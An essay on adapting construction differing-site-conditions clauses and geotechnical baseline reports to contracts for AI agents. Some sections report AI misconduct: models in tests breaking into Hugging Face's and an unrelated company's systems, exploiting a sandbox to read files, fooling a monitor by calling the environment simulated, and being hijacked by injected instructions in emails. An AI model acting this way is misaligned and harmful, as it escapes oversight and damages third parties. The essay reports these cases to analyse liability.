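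Terra Kleen had no contract with the Navy, so it had to seek compensation through a chain of contracts, as those who suffer a loss caused by an AI agent often must. US law lets a main contractor claim from the government on a subcontractor's behalf if the government caused the loss and the main contractor is liable to the subcontractor for it. The main contractor, International Technology, claimed nearly $1.2 million, mostly for Terra Kleen. The court doubted whether it could claim on Terra Kleen's behalf, but did not decide the point because the claim failed for other reasons.

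It failed the first requirement because a second report, which the contract also required the contractor to read, listed samples that were mostly clay. It failed the second because Terra Kleen's chief executive had seen another company's employee scoop the samples from the outside of a large pile of soil, so he knew that they did not show what was in the middle. A less well-informed bidder might have done better on that point, because the test takes account of what the particular contractor knew. Experience of a site can therefore weaken a claim.

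The contractor in the Federal Circuit's *Hamp's Construction LLC v. Secretary of the Army* (2026) also lost on the first requirement. Hamp's was working on flood control along the Trapp Canal in Louisiana. The Army Corps of Engineers had given bidders ten boring logs, which are records of the material a drill passes through at one spot, with eight from the east bank and two from the west. In May 2013, Hamp's found that part of the southwest bank had collapsed, leaving a hole 100 to 200 feet long and 25 feet wide. It decided the bank could not safely carry loaded trucks and worked from barges instead. It claimed $3.9 million and 237 extra days.

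None of the borings came from the places where the bank failed. Hamp's argued that the ten logs were consistent and so implied that the banks along the whole canal were strong enough for trucks. The court disagreed, because there was good evidence that the west bank was different. One of the west bank borings showed a gap filled with slurry, the Corps' drawings showed a steeper drop on that side, and photographs the subcontractor took before bidding suggested that the slope had failed before. The board that first heard the case accepted that Hamp's had a "strong case that it was surprised", but surprise was not enough because the contract indicated nothing about that stretch of bank.

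Hamp's brought only a Type I claim. A Type II claim would have avoided the problem of the silent contract, but it would probably have failed too, because the photographs made the collapse easier to anticipate.

Contractors can sometimes win without any direct description of the ground. In Foster, the contractor was building a bridge over the Terraba River in Costa Rica. To build each pier, it drove a ring of steel sheets into the riverbed, planning to pump out the water and dig inside. At one pier, water burst in so hard that it drained the excavation for the next pier, 90 feet away. At another, eight pumps could not keep the water down. The subcontractor had agreed to build the whole bridge for $937,000, but the claim came to about $1.4 million.

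The Court of Claims found the necessary indication in the design. The plans told the contractor to pour all the concrete "in the dry". They mentioned neither a seal, which is a layer of underwater concrete used when pumping fails, nor the type of concrete a seal requires. They also included a note about how much weight the material under the piers had to bear. A reasonable bidder could conclude from this that the riverbed would be firm and would let in little enough water to pump out. The designer had left out the seals, which cost $40,000 each, so that the contractor would first try to manage without them. The court did not decide whether the boring logs alone would have been enough.

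The recent cases seem less generous to contractors. In Foster, the court thought an indication could be much less definite than a representation. In Hamp's, both sides treated an implied representation and an indication as the same thing, and the Federal Circuit looked for "reasonably plain or positive indications". The two decisions can be reconciled, because the Terraba plans pointed toward dry, firm ground and the Trapp Canal documents pointed toward trouble on the west bank. But a contractor now takes a considerable risk if it bases its price on an inference it could have asked the owner to confirm.

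This requirement also gives owners a reason to leave information about the ground out of the contract, since doing so protects them from Type I claims. But bidders then have to guess again, and they may bring back the contingencies that the clause was meant to remove. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) reported on Hamp's in August 2026 and suggested that a baseline report, in which the owner states the conditions bidders should assume, might have avoided the dispute.

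### The owner's own plans and information

Owners are responsible for some problems even without the clause. The most important example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Spearin* (1918). George Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. A brick sewer six feet across ran through the site, and the government's plans specified how and where to rebuild it. Spearin followed them. Neither side knew that a connecting sewer elsewhere in the yard contained a dam. During a heavy downpour, the new sewer broke and flooded the excavation.

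The government refused to take responsibility and ended the contract when Spearin would not continue. The Supreme Court ruled for Spearin. It repeated the older rule about unforeseen difficulties, but added that a contractor who must build to the owner's plans is not responsible for the consequences of defects in them. Lawyers call this the owner's implied warranty of its design. The usual clauses requiring a contractor to visit the site and check the plans do not remove the warranty, as *Owner's Implied Warranty for Plans and Specifications* explains.

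The warranty and the differing site conditions clause overlap, but the warranty covers only defects in what the owner told the contractor to build, while the clause can apply to a sound design if the ground differs from what the contract indicated. The warranty is also of little use to a contractor that chose the design itself, because the owner specified only the result.

A public owner must also disclose important information that it has and knows the contractor cannot get. According to the 1984 National Academies chapter, this duty covers facts but not the owner's opinions about them. The duty also does not cover information that the contractor could have found through its own experience or a quick inspection. The law is less developed for private owners, although the chapter suggests that the same principles should apply.

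An owner can also mislead bidders by leaving something out. The Army Corps of Engineers normally marked underground pipelines on its drawings but omitted one, and in a 1977 case the court treated the omission as a statement that no pipeline was there.

Foster raised a similar problem. Two government engineers had drawn very different conclusions from the same drilling samples from the Terraba River. The earlier interpretation included a rock that lets water through easily, but bidders saw only the later one, which did not include it. The government's witnesses said that the earlier interpretation was wrong because the engineer had not understood how the river shifted its bed. But the commissioner, the court officer who prepared the case for the judges, reasoned that if the government's own engineer had missed this while supervising the drilling, bidders could hardly have been expected to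 spot it on a visit.

### How owners try to return the risk

Many owners want the lower bids that the clause can bring, but add wording that leaves the contractor with the risk. One method is to require bidders to inspect the site. Federal contracts require this, and a contractor cannot claim for anything a reasonable inspection would have revealed.

The Court of Claims limited this duty to what bidders can readily learn by looking around and asking questions. If they had to hunt for every hidden problem, they would stop relying on the government's borings and go back to adding contingencies to their prices. The bidders for the Terraba bridge were urged to visit in a group on 10 May 1956 and had to submit their prices by 1 June. The commissioner concluded that they did not have to commission a geological study in that time.

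Another method is to label the information unreliable. The Terraba drawings described the drilling data as "for information only", and the government disclaimed responsibility for its accuracy. The Court of Claims endorsed the principle that general disclaimers of this kind cannot defeat the clause. Otherwise the government could encourage bidders to rely on its data and bid lower, then refuse to pay when the data proved wrong.

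The Federal Circuit's *Metcalf Construction Company, Inc. v. United States* (2014) applied the same reasoning to a contractor that had to do its own tests. Metcalf had agreed to design and build housing at a Marine Corps base in Hawaii. A government report described the soil as having a "slight expansion potential", meaning it would swell only a little when wet. The Navy told bidders that the report was "for preliminary information only" and that the winner would have to investigate the soil after signing. But when a bidder asked whether the Navy would change the contract if the soil turned out to be different, the Navy said it would if there was "a major disparity".

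Metcalf's consultant found the soil's potential for swelling was "moderate to high". Discussions with the Navy delayed construction for about a year, and the Navy eventually decided there was no material difference. Metcalf replaced some of the soil and used more expensive concrete, and put the cost of the problem at more than $4.8 million.

The trial court thought the duty to investigate put Metcalf on notice that it could not rely on the report while doing the work. The Federal Circuit disagreed. Metcalf had to set its price before it could test the soil, and the Navy had supplied the report for use in pricing. The word "preliminary" meant that the information might change, but neither that word nor the duty to investigate required Metcalf to bear the cost if it did.

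Metcalf did not win its $4.8 million in that decision. The Federal Circuit sent its remaining claim, that the Navy had broken its duty of good faith, back to the trial court to reconsider under the right standard. The ruling is still strong authority on how to read the clause, because the court had to decide who bore the soil risk before anyone could judge whether the Navy had acted fairly.

A disclaimer can also fail to get a claim dismissed. PubKGroup's *Narrowly Drafted Exculpatory Contract Clauses Unavailing for Contractor's Claim* describes a case in which the Army Corps of Engineers disclaimed responsibility for the accuracy of its specifications and asked a board to dismiss a Type I claim. The board refused, partly because the documents did not make clear whether anyone had tested the site for groundwater, but the contractor still had to prove its case.

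Disclaimers can still be useful. A very specific one may be consistent with the clause. If the government states that it has not tested the northern half of a site and that the contract indicates nothing about it, a contractor will struggle to prove a Type I claim there. The general warning in federal contracts that the government is not responsible for a contractor's own "conclusions or interpretations" also matters. It cannot cancel an indication in the contract, but it is consistent with the result in Hamp's, where the contractor had drawn conclusions about one bank from borings taken elsewhere.

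Private owners and local governments have more freedom, because the law often doesn't require them to use the clause. According to the 1984 National Academies chapter, courts will generally enforce a disclaimer in a contract without the clause unless the contractor can show fraud or bad faith, though they look for ways to stop an owner from making a false statement and then disclaiming it. Even in a contract with the clause, a disclaimer may hold if no law or general policy required the clause.

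Courts also disagree about whether a contractor may rely on information that the owner supplies but excludes from the contract. In City of Columbia v. Paul N. Howard (1983), a federal appeals court allowed a contractor to rely on boring logs in an appendix that the contract expressly excluded. Other courts have refused to consider any document that the contract did not incorporate. An owner that copies the federal clause and then adds a broad disclaimer may therefore pay twice. Cautious bidders will add a contingency to their prices in case a court enforces the disclaimer, and the owner may still have to pay for the rock if the court doesn't.

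## Judging how well the construction clause worked and whether it fits AI agents

Owners have used versions of the differing site conditions clause for about a century, but it is hard to tell how much money it saves because none of the main studies compares similar projects with and without it. Instead, the studies look at how much owners drilled before building, what people in the industry think disclaimers cost, and how much contractors add to their bids for later changes.

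### The tunnel study

In the early 1980s, the US National Committee on Tunneling Technology chose 100 underground projects from the previous 20 years to find out whether better site investigations led to fewer problems. *Geotechnical Site Investigations for Underground Projects* (National Research Council, 1984) explains that the committee's researchers filled in a 15-page form for each project, using bidding documents and interviews with owners and contractors. They found enough information on 87 projects. *Site Investigations And Mined Tunnel Costs* (Daugherty and Waggoner, 1985) reports that three of these were deep shafts and the rest were mined tunnels or chambers, all of them in the US or eastern Canada.

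The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations* advised owners to spend an average of 3 percent of a project's estimated cost on exploring the ground, and to drill 1.5 feet of borehole for every foot of tunnel. For a tunnel 10,000 feet long, that means 15,000 feet of drilling. The gap between the bid and the final cost began to narrow at about 6,000 feet of drilling. Hoek and Palmieri (1998) plotted the committee's data in *Geotechnical risks on large civil engineering projects* and concluded that too little drilling led to significant cost increases.

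It is hard to know how much of the difference the drilling caused. Deep tunnels under mountains are difficult to explore from the surface and may also have the worst ground, which would make drilling look more useful than it is. But owners who expect trouble may drill more, which would make it look less useful. Hoek and Palmieri's chart shows the changes contractors requested, which may be more than owners paid. Some data was missing because claims were still in court, so the sample may leave out some of the worst disputes. The committee admitted that the data did not strictly verify all its judgments.

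The committee was comparing site investigations, so its figures do not measure how well the clause worked. But it concluded that unexpected ground was still the main cause of disputes in underground construction, at a time when most federal agencies already accepted that risk. The National Academies' *Geotechnical Site Investigations* adds that the number of disputes had risen as tunneling methods improved. The newer methods were faster but worked less well in unexpected ground.

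Hoek and Palmieri thought the problem had persisted into the 1990s despite various contract clauses. They cite a World Bank study in which hydroelectric projects in developing countries cost an average of 27 percent more than estimated. That figure includes every cause of overrun, so it is weak evidence about ground conditions. The World Bank left ten power projects out of its charts because they had faced truly unpredictable risks, but those projects matter most for judging a clause about unforeseen conditions.

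Investigation also has limits. Hoek and Palmieri imagine a tunnel 25 kilometers long and 300 meters deep under young mountains. Boreholes every 250 meters would require 30,000 meters of drilling, cost several million dollars, and probably still miss something significant.

### What disclaimers and changes add to prices

Zaghloul and Hartman (2002), in *Construction contracts and risk allocation*, surveyed more than 300 owners, contractors and consultants in Canada and the United States about five common clauses that owners use to pass risk to contractors. The clauses cover uncertain working conditions, delays, indemnities, fixed damages for lateness, and the adequacy of the contract documents. Respondents put the extra cost of these clauses at 8 percent of the price in good conditions and 20 percent in bad ones.

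An owner that deleted the clauses would not save the full premium, because it would then have to pay for the bad ground and the delays itself. It would save only the difference between the premium and those costs, which the survey did not measure. The survey also collected opinions and did not examine bids, and most of the five clauses are not specifically about the ground.

The survey's findings on trust may be more useful. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the risk from these clauses at 4.4 when the two sides distrusted each other and 2.3 when they trusted each other. Part of the premium may therefore reflect how the contractor expects the owner to behave, and better contract wording may not change those expectations.

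In a 2014 article, Patrick Bajari, Stephanie Houghton and Steven Tadelis used bids on California highway paving contracts to measure adaptation costs. These are the costs of a change to the work beyond the cost of the extra work itself, such as those from idle crews or disputes over price. A contractor that expects such costs will raise its bid. They compared bids with the changes that followed and used a model of bidding to separate these costs from profit. They estimated that adaptation costs made up 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid.

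This is better evidence than a survey because the contractors were risking their own money. However, the estimate depends on the model of bidding, includes changes of every kind, and comes from paving, where hidden ground conditions matter less than in tunneling. The estimate also suggests a weakness in the differing site conditions clause. Even if the owner pays a fair price for the extra work, somebody has to pay for the disruption and for the argument about what is fair. Agreeing on rates in advance should shorten that argument.

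### Disputes under different contracts

*When the ground pushes back, contract strategy controls the outcome* (Varkani, 2026) compares three large underground projects for the engineering firm Hatch. On one, the owner kept the ground risk and paid agreed rates for each unit of work. When the contractor found a large cavity, the team dealt with it quickly and at limited cost. On another, a single company handled both design and construction and carried much more of the ground risk. The two sides took nearly three years to settle who was responsible for a buried valley, despite having a detailed baseline report.

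We cannot tell from these three projects whether the contract caused the striking contrast between them, because each had a different contract and a different unexpected ground condition. A buried valley may be harder to deal with than a cavity. Hatch does not name the projects or give their costs, and it sells tunneling advice to owners.

A larger survey found no such pattern. For *Influence of Geotechnical Investigation and Subsurface Conditions on Claims, Change Orders, and Overruns*, Boeckmann and Loehr (2016) surveyed 55 US highway agencies, and 51 replied. According to the National Academies' *Survey Results*, 22 of the 49 agencies that answered a question about ground-related claims and overruns thought the way they organized design and construction had no effect, and 16 did not know. Of the 11 that saw an effect, four reported more problems when one company both designed and built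 the project, four reported fewer, and three did not say which.

None of the agencies described claims and overruns caused by ground conditions as one of its most significant problems. This is weak evidence that the clause works, since federally funded highway contracts usually include it. But contract changes caused by ground conditions cost an average of $74,000, compared with $22,000 for changes of all kinds. Only five agencies provided figures for the ground-related changes.

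The National Academies describe a far larger dispute, over a $73 million bypass in Virginia that finished more than 20 months late. The contractor, AMEC, claimed $25 million for unexpected conditions, defective design and delay. A trial court awarded it nearly $22 million, but higher courts took away much of that because AMEC had not given written notice in time. The clause had set out who should pay for unexpected ground, but the parties still went through three courts.

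The clause doesn't always remove contingencies from bids, either. In a Colorado case that the National Academies also describe, URS bid $10.9 million to clean up soil and demolish foundations. The contract included the clause, but URS still added a contingency of $103,000, about 1 percent of its bid. It later claimed roughly $9 million because the foundations differed from their description. An appeals court rejected the argument that URS had accepted the risk by including a contingency. One bid proves little, but URS would presumably have added more than $103,000 if it had expected to bear a $9 million surprise.

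The protection may also be weakening. NCF's *Changing Trend in Risk Allocation* (2018) argues that US courts and boards have gradually increased the contractor's risk under the clause. The 2026 decision against Hamp's is consistent with that, and contractors who believe their risk has grown may have started adding contingencies again.

The evidence is therefore stronger for measuring the ground and sharing the results than for the claim that the clause saves any particular amount. A company that borrows the clause for an AI agent should not expect a discount of 8 or 20 percent. A better reason to borrow it is that it makes both sides write down what they are pricing.

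### What corresponds to the ground

To use the clause for an AI agent, the parties first have to decide what corresponds to the ground. It could be the model or the deployer's systems.

If the model corresponds to the ground in a construction contract, the developer corresponds to the site owner. The deployer builds its business on a model it cannot see inside, much as a contractor builds on a site it has not excavated. The developer already has test results and can test once for all its customers, as the government could have done for the bidders in Foster. The developer would publish a description of how the agent behaves and pay if the behavior turned out to be materially different.

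One difference is that the owner pays the contractor, so an owner that accepts the ground risk can recover some of the cost through lower bids. A developer receives the fee, so it benefits from accepting the risk only if customers will pay more for an agent with that protection. The owner also keeps the finished bridge, while most of the benefit of an agent's work goes to the deployer.

If the deployer's systems are comparable to the ground at a construction site, the developer is comparable to the contractor. Its agent works with databases, passwords and unwritten business rules that the developer has never seen. Like a construction owner, the deployer orders the work, pays for it and keeps the result. The deployer would describe its systems in the contract and pay if they differed materially from that description.

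These two comparisons agree on most cases, although they seem to put the risk on opposite sides. Under both, the developer bears surprises in the model and the deployer bears surprises in its own systems. This is because a contractor cannot use the clause to claim for a fault in its own excavator. The model is the developer's excavator if the deployer's systems are the ground, and the deployer's systems are its excavator if the model is the ground.

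They disagree when nobody can prove that anything differed from its description. In construction, the contractor then bears the loss, as Hamp's did.

| Situation | If the model is the ground | If the deployer's systems are the ground |
|---|---|---|
| The agent behaves differently from its description | Developer bears the loss | Developer bears the loss |
| The deployer's systems differ from their description | Deployer bears the loss | Deployer bears the loss |
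| Nobody can prove either | Deployer bears the loss | Developer bears the loss |

Suppose that in the purchasing-agent example the vendor's description did not mention credit accounts and the retailer had described its systems correctly. If the model counts as the ground, the retailer has to prove a Type II claim, that opening 40 credit accounts is unusual and materially different from what purchasing agents ordinarily do. It has a reasonable case, but if it loses, it bears the whole $3.0 million. If the retailer's systems count as the ground, the vendor has to show that something about them was unexpected. Nothing was, so the vendor bears the loss.

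This assumes the contract makes the vendor pay for losses. The construction clause on its own would only prevent the vendor from charging extra.

In the PocketOS case, the customer's description of its environment and the vendor's description of its agent might both have been wrong. If PocketOS had told Anysphere that nothing in its staging environment could affect live data, the token would have made that statement false. Cursor's documentation also described guardrails that could stop destructive commands, and a court might treat that as a description of the agent. A contract for an agent needs a rule for when both descriptions are wrong. The construction clause has none because normally only the owner describes the site.

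When three companies are involved, both comparisons can apply at once. The agent vendor builds on the model developer's model and works in the deployer's systems, so it is the contractor in both contracts. It would bear any losses that the other two did not have to pay for. A vendor with little money could not afford that, and might try to pass the risk to the deployer through the standard terms now in use.

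For an inexpensive standard product, treating the model as the ground seems more sensible. The vendor can test the agent thoroughly but cannot inspect thousands of customers' systems, so each customer would bear the losses that nobody can explain. If the vendor has inspected the customer's systems and designed an agent for them, it makes more sense for the vendor to bear those losses. Mayer Brown reports that companies expect something close to this from integrators that select and configure an agent.

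### Models change and ground mostly doesn't

A soil report usually remains accurate throughout the project, but a description of an agent may be out of date after the next update. Hinton (2026), in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*, reports tests in which Anthropic tried to provoke harmful behavior. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. These rates would be much lower in ordinary use, but they show how much an agent's behavior can change from one version to another.

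The construction industry has dealt with some conditions that change over time. The 1984 committee advised owners to keep measuring groundwater for as long as bidders could still use the figures. Contractors have also won Type II claims because material they knew about behaved strangely. In one case, a contractor expected clay, but water seeping through it made it slide. In the Virginia dispute, AMEC complained about high water in a reservoir whose level the Army Corps of Engineers controlled. The state argued that the high water was an act of God, but the court allowed it to count as a differing site condition. A deployer whose vendor's supplier changes the model is in a somewhat similar position to AMEC.

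A bigger difference is that developers shape a model's behavior through training, while nobody designs the ground. According to Hinton, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises in respecting boundaries. It released the version without them, which employees found more usable, and later called leaving them out a mistake. In this respect, a model resembles the sewer plans in Spearin more than the soil in Foster. The owner in Spearin was responsible because it had chosen the design. The same reasoning makes model developers more responsible for a model's behavior than an owner is for its soil, at least where a different training choice would have prevented the harm.

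A model's account of its actions can also mislead whoever investigates a claim. Anthropic's monitoring system flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, and about 50 percent of the same actions when researchers removed the reasoning. The reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and the monitor treated that as permission. On a construction site, a government officer can inspect the rock before anyone disturbs it. The nearest equivalent for an agent is an independent log of its commands and their results.

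### One fault can affect every customer

The construction clause works well for an owner with many sites because bad luck at one site is usually unrelated to bad luck at another. But a faulty AI model can fail for every customer in the same week.

Suppose a vendor has 100 customers like the retailer, each with a 2 percent chance per year of a $3.0 million loss. The vendor earns $40 million a year and has agreed to pay for these losses, which average $6.0 million a year. If the losses are independent, more than five will occur in only about 1.5 percent of years, so $15 million would normally be enough. Now suppose the losses all come from faulty updates, so that each year there is a 98 percent chance of no losses and a 2 percent chance that all 100 customers lose $3.0 million each. The average is still $6.0 million a year, but a bad year costs the vendor $300 million, or seven and a half years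 of revenue.

Real losses will probably fall between these extremes. According to Hinton, each of the four incidents Anthropic reported in September involved a single copy of a model acting independently. But the incidents involved four different Claude models in one partner's tests, so separate agents can go wrong under similar conditions. A vendor that accepts the ground owner's role without limiting its total exposure may be unable to pay in the year its customers most need the money.

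### Ground has no enemies

A criminal can put instructions into a web page or an email that an agent will read, hoping that the agent will follow them and send money, whereas nobody puts rock under a building site to cheat the contractor. An attack that works once may work on other customers, and attackers can change their methods when a vendor fixes the weakness, so past losses are a poor guide to future ones.

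The clause also handles attacks badly. An agent may behave exactly as described until somebody deceives it, and the deployer's systems may also match their description. Without a specific rule, the loss would fall on whichever company was in the contractor's position, whether or not it could have prevented the attack. The deployer might be better placed to control which emails reach the agent, and the vendor to make the agent resist deceptive ones.

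### Harm to outsiders

The construction clause pays for extra work and time. The version for federally funded highways excludes "anticipated profits" and lets states exclude effects on work that has not changed. The clause does not compensate a neighbor whose house cracks during the digging. If the retailer copied the clause word for word, it could not expect to recover its $0.7 million of lost profit or the $0.5 million of claims by suppliers. Even the $1.8 million of unwanted stock would qualify only if it counted as the cost of extra work.

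Several incidents in 2026 harmed or affected organizations outside the contract. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake*, 2026). In one of Anthropic's four incidents, a Claude model doing a security exercise entered an unrelated company's live database. In September, OpenAI found that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Ortutay, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

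The Anthropic incident closely resembles a Type I claim. The instructions described an environment without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. A contract between Anthropic and its testing partner could require whichever of them had promised a closed environment to pay for the consequences. But the company whose database the model entered had not agreed to that contract and could still make a claim against either of them. If the one required to pay under the contract was insolvent, the other might bear the whole cost.

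These incidents are weak evidence of how often customers' agents will harm outsiders. The developers had reduced or switched off safeguards for the tests, and Anthropic believes its released products would have blocked most of the behavior, though it says it does not know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. According to Ortutay, industry critics attribute many such events to the companies' own security lapses. If they are right, those losses came from ordinary carelessness and were foreseeable. The incidents do show that a contract covering only the two companies' own losses would leave out a serious part of the risk.

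### What to keep and what to replace

The most useful parts of the clause are the written baseline and the right to payment without proof of fault. The retailer would have to prove only that the agent's behavior differed materially from the baseline, whereas standard software terms require proof of a breach.

The table shows how the main parts of the clause would need to change.

| In construction | For an AI agent |
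|---|---|
| The owner describes the ground | The developer describes the agent, and the deployer describes its systems |
| The description applies for the whole project | The description applies to a particular version, and the parties review it after a material update |
| The difference must be material | The same, with examples or numbers where possible |
| The contractor gives notice and leaves the ground undisturbed | The deployer gives notice, stops the agent if necessary and preserves the logs |
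| The owner pays for extra work and time | The responsible company pays for listed types of loss, up to a limit |
| The contractor bears whatever it cannot prove | The parties choose who bears unexplained losses and include this in the price |
| The clause does not cover claims by outsiders | An indemnity covers them |
| Losses on different sites are usually independent | A separate limit applies when one fault affects many customers |
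| Nobody attacks the ground | A separate rule covers agents that somebody has manipulated |

The parties should also state in the contract that the baseline takes priority over their own disclaimers. The federal clause survives general disclaimers partly because regulations require it. No such regulation covers AI agents, so a vendor could describe the agent in one document and disclaim the description in another.

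Virginia's highway department has a procedure that could help with the deployer's half of the baseline. As the National Academies describe it, a company that signs a contract to design and build a road gets a fixed period to check the site and the department's documents. It can ask for more money or time if it finds an error that it could not reasonably have discovered before signing. When the period ends, it accepts the risk of any errors it has not reported. If part of the site is inaccessible, the department can agree to start a 30-day period for that part once the company can get in.

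An agent vendor could have a similar period to inspect the deployer's permissions, data and approval rules. At PocketOS, such an inspection might have found the token. But the procedure would be unfair to a vendor with no real access to the systems and too expensive for a customer paying $200 a month. It also would not show how the agent behaves in a shortage, which depends on the developer's half of the baseline.

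## Writing down the behavior both sides expect

Tunnel builders use a geotechnical baseline report to turn uncertain information about the ground into statements precise enough to decide a claim. The owner states which ground conditions bidders should price for, and a contractor that meets worse ones can claim more. American projects first used such reports in the 1970s, according to *Geotechnical Baseline Reports in the FIDIC Emerald Book* (Linde-Arias, Perri and Nwandem, 2022).

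### What a baseline report contains

A tunnel owner normally gives bidders two reports. The data report contains measurements, such as borehole logs and laboratory tests. NEC (2025), a British publisher of construction contracts, advises owners to keep interpretation out of this report. The baseline report contains the interpretation and allocates the risk.

In a sample from the *Emerald Book Training Manual* (Ertl, Ericson and colleagues, 2021), the data for one half of a 1,000-meter road tunnel show rock strengths from 100 to 220 megapascals. The baseline narrows this range to between 150 and 180, so bidders know what to price for. It also includes ten intrusions of much harder rock, which the owner knew about from an earlier project.

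A baseline can differ from the owner's best estimate. In the same sample, a house and a castle above the tunnel could each sink 80 millimeters without damage. The baseline allows only 20 millimeters under the castle because the castle's owner has enough influence to stop the project.

*Crossrail's Experience of Geotechnical Baseline Reports* (Davis, 2017) describes how Crossrail, which built a railway under London, used baseline reports in 34 contracts. In one typical statement, Crossrail told contractors to expect two wells at unknown points along a tunnel, each no more than 2.5 meters across, so a third well would be at Crossrail's expense. In another, it told them they would find no unexploded bombs. Crossrail could not be sure of that, but it took on the risk because it thought nobody could price it. An agent vendor could accept a risk in the same way, by stating that something will not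 happen and agreeing to pay if it does.

The owner and its designer normally write the report. Crossrail's designers wrote the first drafts, and a small in-house team revised them, often substantially. Davis doubts that any one organization's staff would know enough about the ground, the building methods and the contract.

### How the Emerald Book adjusts time and price

In 2019 FIDIC, the International Federation of Consulting Engineers, published the Emerald Book, a standard contract for underground work. It makes the baseline report compulsory, ranks it above the general conditions, and ranks the data report last.

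The contractor states in its bid how fast it can dig through each class of ground. During the work, the parties measure how much of each class there is and recalculate the time using those speeds. Suppose a contractor offers 5 meters a day in granite and 2.5 meters a day in shale, and the baseline is 500 meters of each. The digging should take 300 days. If the tunnel contains 400 meters of granite and 600 of shale, the same speeds give 320 days, and the contractor gets 20 more days. If it manages only 2 meters a day in shale, it gets nothing for the further delay, because it bears the risk of its own performance.

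The adjustment can also shorten the contract, as a list of amendments from FIDIC (2024) confirms. NEC's version changes time-related charges in the same proportion, so a $6.0 million charge would become $6.4 million in this example. But NEC's version never brings the completion date forward.

Ground outside the report's limits counts as unforeseeable, whatever an experienced contractor might have expected, and the contractor can claim for it. Ericson (2019), who helped draft the Emerald Book, adds that a measurement that differs from the report is not enough by itself. The contractor also has to show, as in a Type I claim, that it relied on the report and suffered a loss as a result.

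Linde-Arias and colleagues thought in 2022 that it was too early to judge the Emerald Book, so Crossrail's record is more informative. By January 2016, its contractors had given notice of 321 claims under the baselines. Crossrail had accepted 132 of them, worth £15.25 million, or 0.36 percent of the roughly £4.25 billion of work covered. That is low, but Davis, who helped produce the reports, attributes much of this to thorough ground investigation and had no comparable project to measure against. Only nine of the accepted claims concerned geology, but they included five of the six worth more than £1 million.

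### What goes wrong with baselines

Peaker and Cao, in *Can GBR baselines be reasonably measured during construction?*, describe a contractor whose machine slowed down and wore out its cutters while boring a 3-kilometer water tunnel northeast of Toronto. The owner's baseline for that soil was 20 boulders and 95 cobbles in 2,381 cubic meters. The contractor dug a rescue shaft down to the machine, trucked the soil to a yard and had a consultant log the stones. The 42 cubic meters from tunnel depth contained 666 cobbles and three boulders, compared with the roughly two cobbles and probably no boulders expected from the baseline.

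The owner still resisted for months, arguing that the shaft was not typical of the whole tunnel and that a better machine would have worked. The first point was reasonable, since the contractor had dug the shaft where its machine was already having problems, but it can hardly explain a cobble count nearly 400 times the baseline. Peaker and Cao suspect that pride was part of the reason, because the consultant who wrote the baseline also advised on the claim. They think the contractor would have had great difficulty settling out of court without the count.

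A clear measurement method makes this easier. On another project, the owner's consultant rejected strength tests because the samples were the wrong shape. The contractor then tested properly shaped samples. The result exceeded the baseline, and the consultant accepted the claim, which was for less than C$15,000.

Linde-Arias and colleagues warn against terms such as "may" and "frequent", which each side can interpret as it likes. They also report that many baselines are too cautious, because owners want fewer claims and engineers want to avoid blame. Bidders then charge for bad ground that may not exist. A baseline that is too optimistic attracts low bids and leads to claims later. Hatem reports in *Should Geotechnical Baseline Reports Be the Universal and Exclusive Contractual Basis* that disputes about these reports have increased over the past decade, and that some owners and contractors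 have made claims against the engineers who wrote them.

*The conundrum of the baseline* (TunnelTalk, 2015) includes a proposal to limit the reports to physical facts and warnings and leave the interpretation to contractors. This would protect the engineers, but bidders would go back to basing their prices on their own guesses.

### A baseline for the purchasing agent

The retailer and the vendor in the purchasing-agent example could have written something like this. (The figures are invented.)

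| Line | Statement |
|---|---|
| Tasks covered | Reordering goods the retailer already sells, from suppliers on its approved list |
| Tools and permissions | The agent can read stock levels and place orders of up to $20,000. It has no authority to open accounts or borrow |
| Model version | The model's name, release and safeguard settings, and any other model that may answer in its place |
| Known failures | Wrong item or quantity, costing more than $500: 20 in 500,000 tasks. Credit accounts opened: none |
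| Test conditions | 3,000 simulated tasks with the retailer's product list and normal stock levels |
| Not tested | Shortages at several suppliers at once, and messages written to deceive the agent |
| Counting | Both sides can read the logs. Mistakes with a single cause count once |

The first two lines matter because a failure rate applies only to a particular kind of work. Linde-Arias and colleagues point out that a tunnel dug with explosives and one bored by machine would need different baselines for the same ground. Likewise, an agent that gains a new tool needs a new baseline even if its model has not changed.

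Naming the model in the contract is not precise enough. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model with different safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Fable's safeguards block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, answers instead. A customer who pays for Fable could therefore sometimes get an older model's answer.

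To choose the failures, the parties can follow Davis's advice to start with the conditions that would disrupt the work and write a baseline for each. Davis also advises linking two conditions if only the combination causes trouble, as with rock that is both large and hard. The table therefore counts only wrong orders that cost more than $500. Without that minimum, a mistaken order for a box of pens would count the same as one for a truckload of umbrellas.

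The statement about credit accounts would have helped the retailer most. The first of the 40 accounts would have contradicted it, much as unexpected rock supports a Type I claim. The retailer would also have learned from the list of untested conditions, before signing, that nobody knew how the agent would act in a serious shortage. The parties would still need to agree on who pays for behavior outside any baseline.

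A vendor that writes the baseline alone may be tempted to include a sentence such as "the agent may make errors of any kind", which would make every loss foreseeable. Small customers are unlikely to notice it, so they may need an independent tester or trade association to set a baseline for them.

### What developers already publish

Developers already publish much of the raw material in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. For example, Anthropic disclosed that an external tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, a closed testing environment, to read files beyond the sandbox. Anthropic also reported that the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models.

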